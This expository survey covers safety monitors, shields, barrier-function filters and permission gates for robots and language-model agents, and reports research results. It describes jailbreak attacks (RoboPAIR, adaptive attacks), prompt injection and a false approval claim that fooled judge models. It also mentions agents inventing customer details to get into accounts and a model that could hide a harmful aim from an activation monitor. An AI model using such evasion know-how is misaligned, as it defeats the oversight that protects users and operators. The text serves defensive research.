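Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, instead of setting a continuous force. A computer can work out beforehand which of these actions to forbid in each situation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the result a shield. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

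Engineers supply a rule and a model. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot never enters the hole" or "a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds". The rule must be a safety property, which means that any violation can be detected at a definite moment. The model lists a finite number of situations and everything that might happen next after each action. It can be much less detailed than the real surroundings, but it must include every development that could matter to the rule.

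Imagine a robot on this small grid, where it can move up, down, left or right:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | start | floor | floor |
| **Row 2** | floor | ice | floor |
| **Row 3** | floor | hole | goal |

When the robot enters the ice, it slides one more square in the same direction, whatever the controller commands. The rule is that the robot must never enter the hole.

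The computer works backwards from the violation. A robot in the hole has broken the rule. A robot sliding down the ice has not broken it yet, but no action can save it, so the computer marks that situation as lost too. Every other situation has at least one safe action, so the search ends. The shield then forbids each action that could lead to a lost situation: moving right or left into the hole from the squares beside it, and moving down from the middle of the top row. A check that looked only one square ahead would have allowed the move down. The robot may still cross the ice sideways, and it can reach the goal along the top row and down the right-hand side.

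Alshiekh and colleagues treat this calculation as a game between the controller and its surroundings, and assume that the surroundings always respond in the worst way the model allows. The shield would therefore block the downward move even if the ice carried the robot onwards only occasionally. Under these assumptions, it blocks only the moves it must block to keep the robot safe.

In their water tank example, the shield also takes into account what could happen after an action. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 situations, and the computation took less than a second.

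A shield can go before the controller and give it a list of safe actions, or go after it and replace unsafe choices with safe ones. The second arrangement works even if the controller has finished learning and has no information about the shield. This shield should stay in place after training, because the controller may still choose unsafe actions. If the controller receives the reward for the replacement action during training, nothing trains it to avoid the unsafe one, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop choosing unsafe actions.

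In the experiments, a simulated robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only robots without a shield broke the rules. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learners did their tasks at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster.

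The conditions were favourable, though, because the models of the grids were exact. In a submarine video game, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield got the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The guarantee no longer holds if something happens in the real surroundings that the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation.

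### RoboGuard: rules for robots directed by language models

Shields are designed on the assumption that the relevant dynamics are known. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that the surroundings of language-model agents violate this assumption. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, for example, may work in a building that nobody has modelled. The rules are also difficult to fix in advance, because "Do not harm anyone" has to be made specific to the people and objects in the room.

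*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that divides this work between a language model and a conventional program. RoboGuard sits between the robot and a planner, the language model that turns a user's request into steps such as "go to the doorway".

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the places and objects it detects. A separate language model reads all three, reasons about each general rule in turn and writes specific rules in temporal logic. In one scene with a person, a drill and a doorway, it produced three rules: never go to the person, never inspect the drill, and leave the doorway after entering it. This model does not receive the user's request, so a manipulative request cannot influence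 it directly.

Ordinary software does the rest, translating the planner's proposal into the same logic and checking it against the rules step by step. The robot may carry out the plan only if it passes. Ravichandran and colleagues can therefore guarantee that every approved plan obeys the specific rules, however the planner arrived at it. They can't guarantee that the language model wrote the right rules.

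The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which also wrote the rules. They covered seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Each kind was worded ten ways and run in three simulated environments, giving 210 trials for each type of attack. The planner refused almost all plainly worded requests on its own, so the disguised requests give more informative results. Some of these used a fixed template, and others used RoboPAIR, an automated method that rewrites a request until the planner complies.

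| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the specific rules | not applicable | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | not applicable | 5.2% |

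RoboGuard blocked none of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in every trial without RoboGuard and in none of 35 trials with it. Zero successes in 35 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8% at 95% confidence, so it does not show that the real robot was safer than the simulated one.

The drop from 92% to 2% is large, and the rate stayed low even when attackers could see RoboGuard's internal state. But 5.2% is about 11 unsafe plans in 210 trials, which is far too many for a robot that works among people every day and faces a persistent attacker.

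### What RoboGuard adds to the trusted base

The failures came from the rules, because the checking software enforces whatever rules it receives. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the rule-writing model from reasoning step by step, the rate of unsafe plans in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. In the scene with the drill, the model without reasoning wrote rules that were both less safe and more obstructive, because it left out the rule about the person and banned the doorway completely.

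RoboGuard therefore adds a language model to the trusted base. This fails Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test a language model completely. In these experiments, the planner also used the same model, so a misunderstanding about what is dangerous could affect both the planner and the safeguard. Newer models may be more likely to write good rules, but the hard limit would still apply only to the rules they wrote.

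The trusted base also includes the cameras and software that build the map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no specific rules to enforce and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a rule and blocked the collision. If the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule against the collision.

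Even correct rules cover only the actions they specify. A ban on going to a person does not set a safe speed for passing them. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where continuous motion is critical to safety. A robot like this would still need a safety filter or a backup controller for its motors. Bensalem and colleagues add that RoboGuard uses its map to write rules but does not separately check whether the robot should be operating at all in the current conditions. In their example of a care robot, that separate check blocks a visit to a room during a clinical procedure and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.

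### Three conditions for a safe fallback

All these systems depend on a state that sensors can measure, a known safe action and enough time to take it. The safe action is easiest to find for machines that can stop. A ground robot can stand still, and if RoboGuard rejects a plan, the robot can skip it. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback may be a circle in clear air. A spacecraft near another can drift with its engines off, on an orbit that circles the other at a safe distance.

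A fallback that is safe in one respect may be dangerous in another. For example, pulling up is dangerous while an aircraft is connected to a tanker. An aircraft may also be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system with a separate monitor for each danger. It deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft might leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes longer to build and costs more.

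For a software agent, the easiest fallback is to withhold the next tool call. This works well before the agent sends a payment or an email, but less well halfway through a job, such as when the agent has deleted the old copy of a database and not yet written the new one. The state of a software system is also harder to measure than a machine's, because no short list of numbers describes everything that matters in a company's files and accounts.

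## Barrier functions applied to language models

The barrier method needs a measurable state, dynamics that predict how the state will change, a safe set and a corrective action. Researchers who apply it to a language model have to find a substitute for each.

| | Cart near a wall | Model writing text | Agent calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | Position and speed | The text so far, or numbers inside the model | Files, accounts and other people's systems, mostly unmeasured |
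| **Dynamics** | Equations of motion | Each new word joins the end of the text | Whatever each tool does, only partly known |
| **Safe set** | The track in front of the wall | Text that a scoring model rates as acceptable | A measurable limit such as a budget, or a scoring model's verdict |
| **Corrective action** | Braking | A different word | A different call, or none |

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes conversations and robots with the same equation, in which the next state depends on the current state, the system's action and outside influences such as the user's reply. A guardrail should allow only actions that keep the next state in the safe set, whatever the outside influences are. For language models, however, nobody knows the dynamics or the safe set precisely, so designers use learned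 approximations. Ramnauth and colleagues also point out that a classifier only detects violations, and that preventing them requires a rule that stops the action before it happens.

### Filtering the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token a probability, and other software picks one. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, put a filter between these two stages. The state is the text so far, and the command is the next token. The dynamics are exact because the new state is always the old text plus that token.

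The hard part is the function h. Miyaoka and Inoue wanted text with a positive tone, so they used a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, that rates text as positive, neutral or negative. Their h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter allows a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ γ × h(text so far)

where γ is between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. If the text scores 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the next token must leave the score at 0.4 or higher. The filter would reject a token that lowered it to 0.3, even though 0.3 still counts as positive. It sets the probability of each rejected token to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, no smaller change would satisfy the rule.

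A test of the filter used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and 50 short openings from Reddit that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive tone. Another language model rated the results.

| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Positiveness | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
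| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

With γ = 1, the score is never allowed to fall. The filter then rejected about 350 tokens for each one it added, and one text ended in a string of hashtags. With γ = 0, the score only has to stay at zero or above, so the rule is an ordinary threshold. This did about as well as the values in between, so limiting how fast the score approached zero made little difference in this test. A possible reason is that text, unlike a cart that has to brake early, has no momentum, so the filter can reject a bad token at the last moment.

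RoBERTa was trained on complete texts and may misclassify fragments. The filter might also block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before its second half is generated. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore built a version that checks several tokens at once, which takes longer.

### Steering the model's activations

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier condition inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. BarrierSteer uses the activations at layer 20 as the state.

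To find a safe set, Tran and colleagues recorded activations while models answered harmful prompts, and used an automated classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. They then trained small neural networks to output non-negative values for activations from safe answers and negative values for those from unsafe answers. The labels are coarse, because every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening phrase.

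BarrierSteer treats the change in activations since the previous token as the requested command and assumes that it can replace this with any other change. It does not model how the activations will develop. When they are outside the learned safe set, it calculates the smallest adjustment that moves them back at the required rate. A larger α requires a faster return in this case, although it gave the cart's controller more freedom inside the safe set.

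The tests used nine known attacks, which rewrite harmful requests to get past a model's training. They also used an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Nine known attacks: success before and after | Adaptive attack: success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
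| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

BarrierSteer's training data came from the same known attacks used in the test, although the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack supplied none of the training data, so its results are a better guide to how BarrierSteer would perform against a persistent attacker. That attack's success rate against Gemma varied widely between runs.

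Steering is fast, at 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, and scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate against Qwen to 2.7%, but Qwen then refused 77% of harmless test prompts, up from 29%.

### Planning a recovery

A scoring model for text judges what a model writes, not what happens as a result. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by its consequences, such as hitting an obstacle or exceeding a budget. The failure margin is the remaining distance or the remaining money. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure from then on:

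V = max over policies (min over time of the failure margin)

If V is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. The situations with V ≥ 0 therefore form the viability kernel described in the section on barrier functions.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate it. Their guardrail, ReGuard, reads a text description of the situation and the agent's proposed action. Like the monitor in a Simplex system, it steps in when it predicts that recovery would no longer be possible, and substitutes its own action.

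In the first setting, an agent steered a simulated car between obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. With ReGuard choosing every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 85.2% for a version with direct access to the car's position, 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 31.7% for GPT-4o. Newer general models might do better. ReGuard was worse at judging when to step in, flagging only 56% of the proposed actions from which its own recovery would fail.

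Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with guardrails that flag and block unsafe actions. They trained an equivalent of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped the simulation whenever it raised an alarm. This produced the fewest crashes, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier predicted only one step ahead and raised the alarm too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the driving models.

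This setting is unfavourable to blocking, because the simulated car could not brake.

The second setting was a shopping site where the agent had to get a cart under $50 before checkout. In one example it could remove only five items, so it had to choose the expensive ones. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. The small model ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems. A payment service that declined every total above $50 would have prevented overspending in all eight cases without predicting anything, but the user might have ended up with no order.

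In the third setting, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. When it intervened only if it predicted danger, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard intervened at 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, which is far from minimal. The researchers had given it the correct manoeuvre, so this experiment tested how well it could persuade the driver. The driver could also ignore the advice, so it was not a hard limit.

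### What the guarantees cover

The next-token filter guarantees that RoBERTa's score will not become negative, provided that the text starts with a positive score and some token passes the test at every step. It does not guarantee that a reader would call the text positive. The version that checks several tokens at once produced no non-positive texts, but this was measured only with the score that the filter enforced.

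Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned barriers if their one-step model of the activations is accurate. They acknowledge that the result depends on the barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety and applies to activations rather than the generated text.

Other proofs treat the language model as a system that changes continuously. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) proves that, in such a system, controlling the first token alone is enough to turn any score that meets mild assumptions into a barrier function. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result of this kind that holds for almost every choice of the model's weights.

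Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a buffer that keeps the toxicity score away from the limit. They state that their guarantees concern an idealised model and a toxicity score, not a deployed language model. In their experiment on a toy model with only two tokens, none of the 150 runs crossed the limit, but two entered the buffer, which the proof rules out. A plausible cause is that the software updates in steps, while the proof assumes continuous control.

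ReGuard's equation defines an ideal guardrail, but no proof shows that the trained guardrail matches it. ReGuard's advantage is that it defines failure in terms of distance and money, not a learned score, though it can still mispredict a collision.

When the score is learned, any error in it is also an error in the safe set, and these errors can be large. The barrier condition gives no protection in a conversation that the score wrongly places inside the safe set. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a test of NBF, a filter with a learned barrier for whole conversations. NBF reduced the average success rate of seven kinds of attack against a Llama model from 74.9% to 50.6%. It cut one attack's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5%, but another's only from 98.3% to 87.4%.

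### Dependence on the model's own states

The next-token filter uses the language model's probabilities, but its scoring model takes only the text as input, so the same text gets the same score whatever is happening inside the model that wrote it. Unusual internal representations therefore don't help a model get past this filter, although harmful text in a cheerful tone would pass.

ReGuard does not need access to the agent's weights or activations either, and one trained copy worked with agents of different sizes. The description of the situation must come from the environment, because ReGuard would depend on the agent's honesty if the agent wrote it. ReGuard's missed alarms also matter more with a hostile agent, which could steer towards the situations where they occur.

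BarrierSteer is much less independent of the model. Its correction software is separate, but it measures only the model's own activations. It assumes that future misbehaviour will produce activations similar to those in its training data, which came from models answering harmful prompts. This assumption could fail if a model represented its actions differently when it pursued a harmful aim of its own. The barrier could then remain positive while the model misbehaved. The experiments with attacks by users do not test this possibility.

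### From text to tool calls

Minimal intervention transfers well to language models, since software can calculate the smallest change to a set of probabilities or activations as easily as to a motor command. Acting early is harder, because the safeguard has to predict the effects of a tool call.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a predictive guardrail with four recent models. Before each relevant action, a language model predicted the consequences, and the guardrail blocked the action if the predicted consequences were bad. In digital workflows, the guardrail raised each model's score for respecting limits on tools, files and information by 3 to 10 points out of 100. However, agents with the guardrail used 6.3 times as many tokens, and one model's task completion score fell by 8 points. In simulated household tasks,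 the share of tasks confirmed as safely completed rose for one model and fell for the other three.

The predictions were less reliable further ahead. When the researchers replaced the predicted content with irrelevant text for one model, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from interrupting the agent rather than from the predictions. Running each action first in an isolated copy of the environment, which showed its actual immediate effect, gave a safety score of 84.7, against 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and later actions still broke the rules.

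Planning a recovery also carries over in principle, and ReGuard's results in driving are good evidence that it helps when stopping is not an option. But Pandya and colleagues needed a simulator that reliably predicted the consequences of actions, which is much easier to build for a car among obstacles than for a company's email, files and accounts.

General-purpose agents do not yet have the known dynamics and measured state that barrier functions rely on. When a language model controls a physical machine, an ordinary safety filter at the motors can avoid this problem. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes this arrangement. For a software agent, the closest equivalents to a measured position are simple quantities such as money spent or messages sent. A fixed limit can apply to these directly, without a learned score.

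## Which rules a check before each action can enforce

Software can limit an agent's spending by adding up its payments and refusing any that would take the total over the limit. No check of this kind can enforce certain other rules, such as "every customer who pays eventually gets the goods", even though they sound just as simple.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules an execution monitor can enforce. Such a monitor watches a program and stops it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are examples. The monitor has a record of the program's past steps and the step it is about to take, but no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data.

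### Safety and liveness

When a monitor blocks an action, it also prevents everything that could have followed, including later actions that would have corrected the problem. It can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can repair it. Such rules are safety properties, like those that shields enforce. "Never spend more than 100 dollars" is one, because once a payment takes the total to 101 dollars, no later action can undo the violation.

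A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, as in "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". Even after a thousand steps without a confirmation, one may still arrive at the next step, so there is never a step that the monitor should refuse. In Schneider's example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a payment to do anything except deliver, but the seller can obey by doing nothing.

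Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program does not stop the clock, so the monitor cannot prevent a violation. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's conditions by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

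A monitor cannot enforce rules about leaks either, but for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

### Holding actions back

Some monitors can do more than stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can hold back a program's actions and release them later. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not interfere with a program that already obeys the rule.

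Suppose a rule requires any program that takes an action to eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action while letting the program run as if each one had happened. When the program writes the audit record, the automaton releases everything it has held. If the program never writes the record, none of its actions take effect outside the monitor, so the rule still holds. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

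The pretence fails when an action needs a response from the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it, because no reply comes unless the message was really sent. Payments and most calls to other companies' services have the same problem, so an agent that depends on them gets little of the edit automaton's extra power.

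File changes are easier to hold back. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The monitor records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. From this record it works out what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. If the rules permit everything so far, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

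Tether tracks labels as data moves between files, so it does not have to infer a command's effects from its text. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy passed the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first, even if it doesn't. This is a stricter rule of the kind Schneider described, and it causes some false alarms.

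Sistla and colleagues tested one set of rules on two collections of recorded agent runs, changing only the initial labels on files. The rules stopped every attack in scope, but they also stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The scope covers only runs in which the system could trace every action. It excludes attacks that work through databases or background services, although Tether can refuse all contact with them.

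Tether still enforces safety properties. It must release or drop a network request before the reply can arrive, so it bases its decision on the record up to that moment. Holding changes back gives it better information about each action but doesn't let it guarantee that something good will eventually happen.

### Three rules for an assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents whose actions nobody can undo. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

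- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

A gate examines each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Exact enforcement of a rule means that the gate lets no violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule. The main theorem is that a gate can do this if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to tell whether the history so far obeys the rule.

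Under the theorem, a gate cannot enforce the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". A gate that allows the payment cannot reverse it if no confirmation comes, and one that blocks the payment also stops agents that would have confirmed. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not change which rules it can enforce, though a good substitute may disrupt the user less than a block.

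To enforce the daily cap, the gate needs only a running total for each recipient and day. With a cap of 100 dollars and 60 already sent, the gate allows another 40 dollars but not 41. The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot change, so the clock becomes part of the trusted base. The revocation rule is simpler, because the gate only has to store whether the user has revoked access.

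The rule about personal data is also a safety property, since sending an email that contains such data breaks it at a definite moment. The gate could enforce this rule exactly too if it had an infallible way to detect personal data, but none exists. A home address can appear in a spreadsheet, a photograph or a vague description, so a person or a program has to judge what the content means. The judge is usually a classifier or another language model.

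### Checking the rules in advance

Designers want to find mistakes in a set of rules before an agent runs under them. One basic test is whether the rules can ever block anything, since a mistake in a condition can produce a rule that never applies. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters, each of which can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so answering the question would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no general method can do.

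Ordinary caps avoid this difficulty if their totals only rise and the rules compare each total only with a fixed number. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the checking program has a limited number of cases to check. Recipients also do not affect one another's totals, so the program can check one recipient and apply the result to all of them. The check always finishes and needs a manageable amount of memory, though it could take a long time for a large set of rules.

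A gate can enforce either kind of rule while the agent runs, but if the counters can go down as well as up, the designer may be unable to check the rules beforehand. Even a budget that refunds can replenish is outside the class for which Ray proves that a general check exists, which is a reason to keep caps simple.

### When a fallible judge decides

A check that judges an action's meaning usually gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. A miss is a violation that the gate allows, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The information available about an action determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses, however well the check uses that information.

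More information can help a check tell authorised calls from unauthorised ones. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. The only difference within each pair was the source of the instruction, which was the user for one call and untrusted tool output for the other. A judge that received only the call would do no better than chance. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97% of pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 56%, counting ties as half.

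The chance that a judge misses at least one violation grows with the number an agent attempts. If a judge misses 2% of violations and an agent attempts 50, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, if the misses are independent. That is a strong assumption. If all 50 attempts were copies of one action and the judge always gave the same answer, the chance would be only 2%, but a miss would let all 50 through. An attacker who can search for actions that the judge misses may have a much higher chance of success than 2% or even 64%.

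To keep the chance of any miss over 50 attempts to at most 5%, a designer could aim for a miss rate of 0.1% per attempt. This works even if the attempts are not independent, because the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt. However, a miss rate this low is difficult to demonstrate. Ray's method sets the threshold from the scores of known violations, and it needs at least 999 of them to meet this target without blocking everything.

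This happened in Ray's own tests of 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Ray used half the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it, which left only 17 or 18 malicious instructions for setting the threshold. A 5% target needs at least 19, so every judge blocked everything. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed about 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. Many of the judges were small or old, and none received the conversation around the request, so stronger judges with more context could do better.

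Attackers can also influence the judge. When Ray added a short false claim of approval to the malicious instructions, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The other three, including two Claude models, showed no clear change. The claim would not affect the daily cap or the revocation rule, because neither depends on the judge.

### What the agent does after a block

These tests score a fixed list of actions, but a deployed agent may respond to a block by giving up, asking the user for help or trying something else. Ray constructs two systems whose behavior and judge scores are identical as long as the gate allows everything. After a block, one system stops and the other may propose a new violation. A test on recordings made without the gate cannot distinguish the two systems, so it cannot predict how much blocking will be needed for safety.

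Ray therefore ran a small agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, through 949 AgentDojo tasks containing prompt injections. It attempted every task without a gate and then with each of two judges.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tool calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |

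The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most of the agent's actions. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it still cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge had separated violations from harmless actions better in a static test of 60 tool calls, but its effect on attacks here could have been due to chance. The two judges used different thresholds, so the experiment does not show that smaller judges are safer.

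A second run of 389 tasks shows more directly how the agent reacts to the gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. In the cases where attacks succeeded only with the gate, blocking one action had apparently led the agent to take different actions, and another attack then worked. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but a test on a fixed list of actions could not have revealed any of it.

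*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that catching bad actions may do little for the user. The researchers tested two open models on simulated airline and shop customer service, with the same model acting as both agent and checker. The checker caught up to 94% of proposed actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks within the rules. Agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one.

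Without a checker, the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks within the rules, so checking was not the main reason for the low completion rate. Most of their apparent successes without one broke a rule, often because the agent had invented a customer's details. The checker was not a hard limit, because the system let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row. This happened in under 1.5% of the episodes with a checker. Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

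In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got much better results on the same customer-service benchmark, using stronger models and exact rules instead of a judge. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against formal rules about the order of actions and the data involved. For example, the agent can open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer who owns it. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

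With Agent-C, every run obeyed the written rules, up from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so some runs that would have broken a rule completed the task properly instead. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds that a check can also help by blocking a bad change to a database that would have made the task impossible to finish. How much a check hinders an agent therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can find a permitted way to do its job.

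### The gap between the rule and the harm

Even a gate that enforces its rule perfectly blocks only the actions the rule describes. Schneider's rule "send nothing after reading a file" works only if the monitor's definition of sending covers every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Finding them all takes detailed knowledge of the system, which the theorem does not provide.

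Meaning can also get lost when someone turns a sentence into a formula. In the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so other software has to. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Newer models may do better, and Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could write rules for Agent-C, but someone still has to check that the rules mean what the designer intended.

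Some rules fail to capture the harm they are meant to prevent, even before anyone formalises them. The rule "Identify the customer before opening an account" is supposed to keep strangers out. In one of Sah and colleagues' examples, the user declined to give any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded in the simulated shop, and the agent got into an account. A check that required only a successful lookup would have allowed this. Sah and colleagues propose requiring every identifier to appear in earlier tool results, which would catch many invented identifiers but would not prove the user's identity.

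The assistant's daily cap has a similar weakness. A limit of 100 dollars per recipient does not limit total spending if the agent can pay any number of recipients. A cap on the total would fix this, because software can count that too.

Often there is no such number. A coding agent with permission to edit a payroll program could add a subtle error to the calculation without opening a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden address. Sistla and colleagues conclude that a formal guardrail cannot prevent an attack that breaks no system-level rule unless it also makes the agent less useful. In the payroll case, a rule strict enough to prevent the error would also stop the agent from editing the program.

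## Permission systems: deciding which actions an agent may take

The coding agent in the payroll example could corrupt the calculation because someone had given it permission to edit the program. A permission system determines which files an agent may change, which tools it may call and with which arguments, and which actions need a person's approval first. Companies have used such systems for employees and ordinary programs for decades, and agents make one of the systems' oldest problems worse.

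### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

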